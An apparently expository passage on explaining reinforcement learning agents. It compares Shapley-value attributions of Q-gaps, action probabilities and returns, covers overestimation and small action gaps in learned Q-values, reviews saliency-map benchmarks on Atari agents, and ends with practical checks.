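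The taxi example also shows how easily people can invent an explanation for a Shapley value. The 2023 paper reported that the taxi's y coordinate contributed much more to performance than its x coordinate, and attributed this to the heavy penalty for attempting a pick-up in the wrong place. Beechey and colleagues later found that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. They say the original discussion wasn't entirely wrong but considered only some combinations of features. They recommend treating such explanations as hypotheses and testing them. In Minesweeper, for example, some unopened squares with mines had negative outcome scores. The researchers guessed that seeing an unopened square makes the agent more likely to open it, and the behaviour scores supported this.

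The 2023 paper measures a feature's importance over a whole task by hiding features in every state, computing the effect on the return, and averaging the resulting Shapley values over the states the agent visits. In Gridworld-B this gives 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. The order makes sense because the agent can decide whether to go east from x alone, while y can lead it to the wrong action.

The same kind of averaging cannot rank features for behaviour or predictions, because every feature's average is zero. In Gridworld-A, for example, y gets −0.5 in the bottom row and +0.5 in the middle row. In general, the average of f(C) over all visits is the same for every set C, so adding a feature does not change f on average. A global ranking for these targets needs another measure, such as the average absolute score.

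### From Q-gaps to action probabilities

These targets are different, but for some agents there are exact links between them. For a softmax agent, the log-odds of a against b equal the Q-gap divided by the temperature, because the denominators of the two probabilities cancel:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)}{\tau}$$

Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's share of the log-odds equals its share of the Q-gap divided by the temperature. With τ = 2, a feature that accounts for 3 points of the gap accounts for 1.5 of the log-odds. This holds for both the conditional and the marginal approach, as long as we use the same one for the log-odds and the Q-gap.

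It doesn't carry over to SVERL's behaviour scores, which divide up a probability. Suppose τ = 1 and an unknown feature makes the gap between two actions either 0 or 6, equally often. The average gap of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95%, but the two gaps give probabilities of 50% and 99.8%, which average only 75%. Probabilities also level off, so raising the gap from 6 to 12 hardly changes the agent's behaviour although it doubles the log-odds. The greedy agent in Gridworld-A is the extreme case, where y changes the size of a gap but not the probability of any action.

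The log-odds also compare only two actions, even when the agent has three or more to choose from. A feature can raise the log-odds of a over b and still lower the probability of a, if it makes a third action much more likely.

### From action probabilities to performance

Q-gaps also connect behaviour to performance. Suppose the agent can never return to state s. Hiding features then affects a single action, after which the agent follows its usual policy, so

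$$f_{\text{out}}(C) = \sum_a \pi_C(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

The Q-values here don't depend on C. Linearity therefore gives feature i's contribution to performance as a weighted sum of its contributions φ_i(a) to the probability of each action:

$$\phi_i^{\text{out}} = \sum_a \phi_i(a)\, Q(s,a)$$

The action probabilities sum to 1 whichever features are known, so a feature's contributions to them sum to 0. We can then subtract the same number from all the Q-values without changing the result. If we subtract Q(s,b) for some action b, only Q-gaps remain:

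$$\phi_i^{\text{out}} = \sum_{a \neq b} \phi_i(a)\,\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\big)$$

With two actions, a feature's contribution to performance is its contribution to the probability of one action, multiplied by that action's Q-value minus the other's. At the car's second junction, left has a Q-value of 9 and right has −1, a gap of 10. The direction contributes 0.25 to the probability of left, so it contributes 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to performance. At the first junction the gap is 0, so the contribution is 0. Both results match the table.

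The formula also explains a puzzling result from the 2023 paper. In one state of a third grid, Gridworld-C, x contributes more than y to the probability of the best action, north, but the two contribute equally to performance. Knowing x also makes the worst action, east, more likely. Because the Q-values of north and east are far apart, the formula gives this increase extra weight, which cancels the advantage of x.

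If the agent can return to s, the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose one feature tells the agent which move is right. The right move leads to a return of 9, and the wrong move loses 1 point and leaves the agent where it was, so the Q-values are 9 and 8. Without the feature, the agent makes the right move only 20% of the time, so the formula gives the feature a contribution of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. But the agent lacks the feature every time it is in this state, so it makes four wrong moves on average before leaving, and the actual contribution is 4. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) covers this case by using Q-values that depend on which features are hidden.

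The Q-gap is therefore useful both as a target for attribution and as a weight that shows how much a feature's influence on the action matters for expected return.

### When the actor and critic are separate

The link between Q-gaps and log-odds doesn't hold for an actor-critic agent, because no formula relates the actor's outputs to the critic's estimates. A feature can affect the critic's estimates without affecting the actor's outputs, even when both are well trained.

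The two-feature example shows this if we give the agent an accurate critic and a separate actor. Suppose the two features are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the actor always chooses the better action. In the state with S1 = 0.5 and S2 = 0.4, the Shapley values are:

| Target | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| State value (prediction) | 0 | 40 |
| Probability of +1 (behaviour) | 0.5 | 0 |
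| Return (outcome) | 0.5 | 0 |

The state value is 100·S2 + |S1|, and |S1| is 0.5 on average, so learning that S1 is 0.5 doesn't change the prediction.

The link between behaviour and performance still holds for actor-critic agents, because it depends on the actor's probabilities and the true Q-values of the actor's policy, not on the critic's estimates.

Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues found a difference of this kind in trained agents (*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, 2026). They trained PPO agents on 16 simple video games at several image resolutions. The actor and critic shared the layers that process the image but had separate outputs. For one game, Starpilot, where the player dodges small projectiles, they mapped how strongly each pixel affected the state value and the log-probability of the action. They then measured the share of pixels in each map whose effect was below 10%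 of the map's near-maximum.

For the policy of a network called Impoola, this share rose from about 72% at 64 × 64 pixels to 82% at 112 × 112. The remaining pixels were mostly on the agent, nearby enemies and projectiles. The value map stayed broad at every resolution. Trumpp and colleagues had expected this because a state value is an assessment of the whole scene. But with the older Impala network, the policy map also stayed broad at higher resolutions, so a focused policy map depends on the architecture as well as the target.

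This is modest evidence for a mismatch, because it comes from one game and the share of pixels measures how spread out a map is, not which objects it covers. A broad value map could include everything the actor uses. In Greydanus and colleagues' maps for Breakout, the value depended on the tunnel and the policy on the ball and paddle, which shows more directly that an actor and critic can depend on different things.

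### Approximating the scores in larger tasks

Exact SVERL scores take a lot of computation because each added feature doubles the number of feature sets, and each payoff is an average over states. The version of Minesweeper that Beechey and colleagues analysed has only 16 squares but 65,536 feature sets and about 175,000 states, so one explanation involves roughly 11 billion terms. They describe this as close to the limit for exact calculation.

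Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, replaces most of this work with neural networks. One network learns the payoffs. For behaviour, it is trained to predict the probability that the agent gives an action in the full state, using a copy of that state with a random set of features blanked out. Different states can look the same after blanking, so the network's best prediction is the average of their probabilities, which is exactly π_C.

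Another network learns the Shapley values. Its training objective penalises it when the shares of the features in C don't add up to what those features achieve together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(f(C) - f(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat\phi_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

With the right sampling weights for the sets C, the Shapley values solve this problem, provided the shares of all features sum to f(F) − f(∅). The method enforces that condition afterwards by spreading any remaining difference equally among the features. Once trained, the network can produce the scores for any state in a single pass.

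Outcomes are the hardest target to explain, because each pair of state and feature set defines a different modified policy with its own return. FastSVERL trains one value network that takes the state to be explained and the feature set as extra inputs, instead of solving a separate learning problem for each pair.

Beechey and Şimşek checked their estimates against exact values on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for behaviour payoffs, outcome payoffs and outcome Shapley values. Errors in one network made the networks that depended on it less accurate. A mean squared error below 0.01 means a typical error below 0.1, but an error close to 0.1 would be large for a share of 0.25.

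They can also skip the payoff network. For each training example, they draw one random state that matches the known features and use the agent's action probability there instead of the average. This is noisier, but it roughly halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact payoffs. Explanations can also be updated while the agent is still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, errors rose sharply when the policy changed quickly, but they stayed fairly low with 10 or 50.

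In a family of grid tasks, the amount of training grew with the number of states but hardly with the number of features. The largest test was a Mastermind game with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Both networks converged within about a million updates, but their accuracy couldn't be checked because nobody can compute the exact scores for a game of that size.

One explanation from this game shows why that matters. The agent has to find a four-letter code made of As, Bs and Cs. After guessing AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, it guesses CCCB. Most of the credit in the scores goes to guesses 2 to 4, and almost none to the first. Beechey and Şimşek find this sensible and describe the first guess as redundant by this point.

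This seems to be a mistake. The clues for guesses 2 to 4 leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. The clue for the first guess, one letter in the right place, rules out CCBC and so determines the code. The agent may have picked the right code without using that clue. Or the later guesses, which the agent chose after seeing the clue, may already reveal most of the information in it. The approximation may also be wrong. Without exact scores, we can't tell which explanation is correct.

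### Copying the policy's output

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) also attributes the policy's output and then builds a simpler policy to imitate it. A neural network compresses the Atari screen into 16 features. ReShap records the agent's action in each state over 1,000 episodes, computes Shapley values for the features, and fits a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the recorded actions.

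In Ms. Pac-Man, the decision trees scored almost as many points as the PPO and DQN agents they copied. Logistic regression scored 74% as many points as the PPO agent and 87% as many as the DQN agent, and linear regression scored 64% and 42%. But the Shapley values aren't used to fit these copies, so the scores aren't evidence that the attributions are right. The 16 features also have no names, which makes a rule such as "feature 13 is above 0.81" hard to interpret.

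An A2C agent, another actor-critic type, took the same action throughout Ms. Pac-Man, and its features had almost no importance. This result is correct if importance measures the effect on behaviour, as it is for the agent that always goes north. The critic's value estimates may still depend on the ghosts.

For deterministic policies, Qian and colleagues give a payoff formula that averages the actions themselves. Beechey and colleagues had already warned in their 2023 paper that this makes no sense for discrete actions. If the moves are numbered 0 to 8, the average of moves 0 and 8 is move 4, which may have nothing to do with either. Renumbering the moves would also change any scores from this formula. Linear regression has the same weakness because it predicts an action number and rounds it. In RoadRunner, a game with 18 actions, its score fell to almost zero.

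The LunarLander results show that matching a policy's output is different from matching its performance. The decision tree agreed with a DQN agent in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%, but the tree earned only 46% of the agent's return, while logistic regression earned 198%. The agreement rate gives every state equal weight, whereas the return lost by taking a different action depends on the Q-gap. A copy can also outperform a weak agent by differing from it in states where the agent chooses badly.

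### The case for explaining values

The 2023 paper claims that Shapley values for a value function have no relation to an agent's performance or behaviour. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues treat predictions as one of three legitimate targets of explanation and object mainly to reading value scores as explanations of behaviour. The later position is more convincing because people sometimes want to understand the value estimate itself.

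In Minesweeper, for example, opened squares raise the predicted return and unopened squares lower it, which shows that the agent has learned to expect worse results when more of the board is unknown. An observer may also want to predict how well an agent will do from information the agent doesn't use. The distance on the road sign is useful for this even if the car only follows the arrows.

Values also help explain choices one step earlier. If a leads to state s′ and b leads to state s″, with immediate rewards r_a and r_b and no randomness, the Q-gap is

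$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = r_a - r_b + \gamma\,\big(V(s') - V(s'')\big)$$

Suppose the agent in the two-feature example first has to choose between two rooms, with no discounting. S1 is 0.5 in both rooms, while S2 is 0.4 in the first and −0.4 in the second. The rooms' values are 40.5 and −39.5, so the Q-gap is 80. The value scores for S2 are 40 in the first room and −40 in the second, and those for S1 are 0 in both. Subtracting the second room's scores from the first's gives S2 credit for the whole gap. S2 is the only reason to prefer one room to the other, although it has no influence on what the agent does inside either room.

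## When learned Q-values can be trusted as explanations

A learned Q-value is an estimate and can be wrong. How much this matters depends on what we want to know. An explanation of why an agent chose an action needs fidelity, meaning it must describe what the agent computed. An explanation of why the action was good must also be true of the task.

Suppose a car with a greedy policy has learned Q-values of 6 for left and 5 for right, but ice on the left makes the true values 3 and 5. The car goes left because its Q-value for left is one point higher. That correctly explains its choice, but it would mislead anyone deciding which way to drive. Conversely, the Q-values may be accurate while the attribution method misrepresents how the network computes them.

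### Overestimation

Q-learning updates each estimate using the highest estimated Q-value in the next state. If the estimates contain errors, the highest one is more likely to be too high than too low. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be +1 or −1. The maximum is +1 in three of the four combinations and −1 in the other, so it averages 0.5, even though each estimate is right on average.

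The problem grows with the number of actions, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show. If m actions have the same true value and the errors fall evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by an average of

$$\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

This is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for the 18 actions of the full Atari controls. The errors don't have to be random. If all the actions have the same true value, and their estimates average to that value but don't all equal it, the highest estimate must be too high.

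The same estimation errors inflate state importance, the highest Q-value minus the lowest. On average, the lowest estimate is too low by as much as the highest is too high, so in a state where the choice of action makes no difference, state importance averages 0.67 with two actions and 1.79 with 18. With two actions, 0.67 is also the average Q-gap in favour of the preferred action. Even an attribution method that divided this gap perfectly among the features would only be dividing up estimation error.

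Van Hasselt and colleagues also compared the predictions of DQN agents with the discounted returns that the trained agents collected. In the six Atari games they show, the predictions were consistently too high. In two of the games the overestimation was extreme, and the agents' scores fell when it began.

Double DQN reduces overestimation by using one network to pick the best next action and another to evaluate it. An error that leads the first network to pick an action is then less likely to inflate that action's estimated value too. This brought the predictions much closer to the actual returns. But the second network is only an older copy of the first, so their errors aren't independent, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as partial.

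If all Q-values in a state are too high by the same amount, the Q-gaps are still correct. But if that amount differs between states, it distorts attributions of a single Q-value much as reward shaping does. In practice, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, the errors also differ between actions, so Q-gaps can be wrong too.

### Actions the agent rarely takes

An agent usually has much less experience of the actions it rejects, and errors in those actions' Q-values can last longer. If a greedy agent overrates an action, it takes it, gets less reward than expected and corrects the estimate. If it underrates an action, it may not take it, and can then correct the estimate only through random exploration or what it learns from similar situations. An explanation such as "turning right was worth 10 points less" may therefore depend on a handful of attempts early in training.

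Van Hasselt and colleagues show the effect of missing data using an example with ten actions that are equally good in every state. For each action, they fitted a curve to the exact true values at a few states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The ten curves disagreed even though the values had no noise, and in almost every state the highest curve was above the true value. Errors were larger where the sampled states were further apart. A more flexible curve passed through all the sampled points but was less accurate between them.

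The experiment left out states rather than actions, but a rarely taken action leaves the same kind of gap in the data. Neural networks are also so flexible that they can fit an agent's experience closely and still give poor estimates for what it hasn't tried.

### Gaps smaller than the error

Q-gaps are often tiny compared with the Q-values. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent for the Atari game Seaquest with an average Q-value of 15 and an average gap of 0.04 between its best and second-best actions. A 1% error in one Q-value would be 0.15, almost four times the gap. Errors shared by both Q-values cancel out, so the gap may be more accurate than this suggests, but a small error in only one of the Q-values can reverse the ranking of the two actions.

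Such reversals seem to be common during training. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that a DQN agent's greedy action changes in a large fraction of states within a few updates. Each update uses a small batch of experience but also changes the network's outputs for states outside that batch (*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, 2024).

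Two copies of an agent saved moments apart during training can prefer different actions in the same state. An explanation of each copy's Q-gap (the difference between the two actions' Q-values) could be faithful to that copy, but the two explanations would support opposite preferences. The preference stops changing once training ends, but a gap that kept changing sign during training is still poor evidence about which action is better.

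### Making the gaps larger

Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, try to make greedy choices less sensitive to errors by changing how the agent learns. Their example is an agent that can repeatedly eat cake or abstain. Abstaining earns nothing and changes nothing. Eating earns 1 point but half the time leads to a bad state with a value of −2(1 + ε)/γ, from which there is no return. The best policy is to abstain, which has a value of 0. Eating once and then abstaining has a Q-value of

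$$Q(\text{eat}) = 1 + \gamma \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{-2(1+\varepsilon)}{\gamma} = -\varepsilon$$

The Q-gap is only ε, so an error slightly larger than ε can make the agent eat. A greedy agent would then eat every time, and its value would be −ε/(1 − γ/2). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, eating once lowers the value by 0.10 and eating every time lowers it by 0.18. The ordinary Q-gap therefore explains why the agent doesn't eat cake this once, but someone who asks why it never eats cake may have the larger loss in mind.

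Bellemare and colleagues' "consistent" update rule assumes that if an action leaves the agent in the same state, the agent will take that action again. A second rule, advantage learning, starts from the ordinary target T(s,a), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then subtracts a share α of the current gap:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow T(s,a) - \alpha\,\big(\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

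If the agent stores its Q-values exactly, both rules lead to an optimal policy and the correct state values, but they lower the Q-values of worse actions. Solving the advantage-learning equation shows that the gap between the best action and each worse one equals the ordinary gap divided by 1 − α.

| Learning rule | Q(abstain) | Q(eat) | Q-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
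| Consistent rule | 0 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| Advantage learning, α = 0.9 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Larger gaps seem to help agents play better. In a test on 60 Atari games, advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN in 37 games and lower in one. Bellemare and colleagues closely examined an episode of Space Invaders and found that advantage learning produced much larger gaps than DQN, along with lower and more realistic value estimates. They suspect that larger gaps reduce overestimation, because taking a maximum inflates estimates most when the Q-values are close together.

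The mean-expansion layer, which Nagarajan and colleagues introduce, leaves the learning rule alone and changes the end of the network. The network first puts out one number z_i per action, and the layer adds k times the mean of these numbers to each:

$$Q_i = z_i + k\,\bar z$$

With k = 2, outputs of 3 and 1 become Q-values of 7 and 5. The gap is 2 before and after, so the layer doesn't widen gaps by itself. It does change how the agent learns, because correcting an error in one action's Q-value now changes all the Q-values in that state. In a table with four actions and k = 4, an update that would normally raise one Q-value by 1 raises it by 7 and the other three by 6. The agent can learn the general level of the Q-values quickly, while the gap between the updated action and the others still changes by 1.

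On 57 Atari games, a DQN agent with this layer matched ordinary DQN's best overall performance in 40% of the training time. Overestimation fell in every game. The gap between the two best actions, measured relative to the average Q-value, rose in most games. Nagarajan and colleagues use this ratio because the layer leads to much smaller Q-values. But smaller Q-values by themselves make the ratio larger, so the results don't show that the gaps grew. For example, if the Seaquest agent's gap stayed at 0.04 while its average Q-value fell from 15 to 10, the ratio would rise by half.

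The overestimation results show little about the Q-values of rejected actions, because the researchers compared predictions with returns only for the actions the agents took.

It is therefore risky to compare gap sizes between agents. The three learning rules in the cake example lead to the same behaviour under the same rewards, but their gaps range from 0.10 to 1.00. Rescaling the rewards also changes the gaps, but we can correct for that by dividing by the state value. This correction doesn't work for advantage learning, which widens the gaps without changing the state value.

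Comparing states within one agent is safer. Advantage learning multiplies every gap by the same factor, which preserves the ranking of states. The consistent rule can change the ranking, because its effect depends on how likely an action is to leave the agent in the same state. To compare two agents, we can measure how much return each one loses by taking the other action, using the same rewards and discount factor for both.

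### States that could never occur

Even an accurate Q-function can give misleading attributions if the method tests it on impossible inputs. Painting over Pac-Man, for example, produces a screen the game would never show. The agent has never received a reward after such a screen, so its training doesn't determine what the Q-values should be. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's output may not be meaningful for images like this. Greydanus and colleagues blur part of the screen instead, which changes the image less, but the game doesn't produce partly blurred screens either.

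A variant of the two-feature example shows why this matters. Suppose S1 and S2 were always equal during training. The Q-value of +1 is then 101 times either feature, and a network could learn 101·S1, 100·S2 + S1 or 101·S2. All three are correct in every state that can occur. When both features are 0.5, each gives a Q-value of 50.5, but removing a feature has very different effects:

| Learned function | Fall in Q if S2 is set to 0 and S1 stays | Fall in Q if S1 is set to 0 and S2 follows | Fall in Q if S2 is hidden but S1 is known |
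|---|---|---|---|
| 101·S1 | 0 | 50.5 | 0 |
| 100·S2 + S1 | 50 | 50.5 | 0 |
| 101·S2 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 0 |

The scores in the second column correctly show how the three networks differ, but they differ only in states that never occur. Explaining a Q-gap has the same problem, since a network could learn the gap as either 2·S1 or 2·S2.

The third column uses Wang and colleagues' causal propagation and assumes that S1 causes S2. Setting S1 to 0 then produces a possible state, but setting S2 to 0 leaves S1 unchanged and again produces the impossible state.

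The last column uses conditional sampling, as Beechey and colleagues mostly do. Knowing S1 reveals S2, so hiding S2 changes nothing. If both features average zero, each has a Shapley value of 25.25 in all three networks. These values describe what each feature reveals about the Q-value, but they can't show which feature a network uses. Conditional sampling also requires a good model of which feature values occur together.

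We could also replace part of a state with something that occurs in real play, such as another valid position for an enemy. This works well if the replacement fits the rest of the state. In the example, a new value for S2 alone wouldn't fit, because no real state combines S1 = 0.5 with a different S2, so we would have to replace both features. Atrey and colleagues do something similar by editing the game's internal state and letting the game draw the screen. The picture is then always consistent, but the situation can still be new to the agent. One of their edits made the displayed score start at 3,000 and count down, which doesn't happen in normal play.

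The best method depends on the question. An impossible state can help show which inputs a network uses, as long as nobody reads the result as a prediction about real play. Questions about real situations require a realistic replacement.

### Testing saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues found 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence for 46 claims about agents. Only three of the claims had further experimental support. They then tested three hypotheses of their own in Breakout and in Amidar, a maze game with enemies. They used A2C agents, which have no Q-values, and saliency maps based on changes in the network's action scores. The experiments therefore test attribution of the policy, not of a Q-value or Q-gap.

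In Breakout, the map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The first map may still have been faithful to the agent in that one position, in which case the mistake would be the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels.

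In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Changing the display in four ways reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same pattern as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27. The display apparently did affect the agent, as the saliency map indicated, but the map's brightness was a poor measure of how much. Measurements over 1,000 frames and an experiment that moved the enemies also showed no meaningful relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although enemies had seemed more salient when they were close.

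*Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps for explaining Atari agents* tests the maps themselves, using DQN agents in four games and 1,000 states per game. Huber and colleagues start with either a black image or random noise and restore the most salient pixels first. They decided against deleting the most salient pixels first because they considered it too similar to how these maps are made.

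They track either the Q-value, as a test of value attribution, or the advantage, which is closer to the agent's preference. Neither compares two named actions. These are average scores for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

| Map | Q-value, black start | Advantage, black start | Advantage, noise start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

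Occlusion blacks out patches and records how far the Q-value falls. As we might expect, it did better on the Q-value, while SARFA, which looks for features specific to the chosen action, did better on the advantage. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the game score, but the other methods' maps often did. The score helps to predict future reward but is little help in choosing a direction, much like S2 in the two-feature example.

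When the test started from noise, both maps did worse than a random one. A version of SARFA that used noise instead of black patches raised its score on that test to 1.12, but it did about as badly as a random map when the test started from black. A good result may therefore mean only that the map and the test distort the image in the same way. The partly restored images are also screens that the game would never show.

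The benchmark also explains why the maps of Greydanus and colleagues barely changed when the researchers randomised the network's output layer. The formula for these maps adds up changes in the outputs for all actions. When the researchers used only the chosen action's output, the maps depended much more on what the network had learned.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) combine several such safeguards in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They measure each object's total saliency on a fixed set of inputs throughout training, so any change must come from the network. They also compare agents under controlled conditions, repeat key results with other saliency methods and test the agents' behaviour, for example by recolouring the bricks in Breakout. They report that differences in the saliency maps matched measurable differences in behaviour,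 including an agent's overreliance on redundant sensory information.

This is better evidence than a few selected images, but it doesn't isolate Q-gap attribution either. A DQN's outputs are Q-values, while PPO and A2C agents have separate policy outputs, so some differences between algorithms could come from explaining different kinds of output.

### Checks to run

A user who wants to rely on a Q-gap can start by training several Q-networks, ideally on the same experience and for the same policy, and computing the gap in each. The spread of the gaps matters more than the spread of the Q-values:

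| Network | Q(left) | Q(right) | Q-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 47.9 | 47.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 49.0 | 48.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 0.5 |

The Q-values for left have a standard deviation of about 2 across the five networks, five times the average gap, but every network prefers left by a similar amount. If the gaps ranged from −2 to 3, the preference would probably be an accident of training. Even when all five networks agree, they could be wrong that left is better, because they could lack the same data or share the same bias. When they disagree, the gap still explains why a particular greedy agent went left, but the reason is unreliable.

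We can test the preference directly with a simulator. We put the agent in the same state many times, make it take each action in turn, let it follow its usual policy afterwards, and compare the average returns. The returns must use the same discounting and reward limits as the agent's training. Nagarajan and colleagues, for example, limit each reward to between −1 and 1 when they check predictions, because their agents learned from rewards with the same limits.

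Confirming a small gap takes many runs. If returns have a standard deviation of 5, about 200 independent runs per action are enough to make a difference of 1 point twice its standard error. A difference of 0.04 would take 125,000 runs per action. Using the same random events for both actions can reduce these numbers considerably. For an agent trained with advantage learning, only the sign of the measured difference should match the Q-gap, because the learning rule inflates the gap's size by design.

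If the simulated returns favour the rejected action, the Q-gap can still explain the agent's choice, but as a mistake. The feature attributions may help find the source of that mistake if they are faithful to the network. We can check this by repeating them with a smaller and a larger perturbation and with a different replacement, such as noise instead of black. Some change in the scores is normal, but if a different feature ranks first each time, the ranking depends on the test, and we shouldn't present any one of those features as the reason for the agent's choice.
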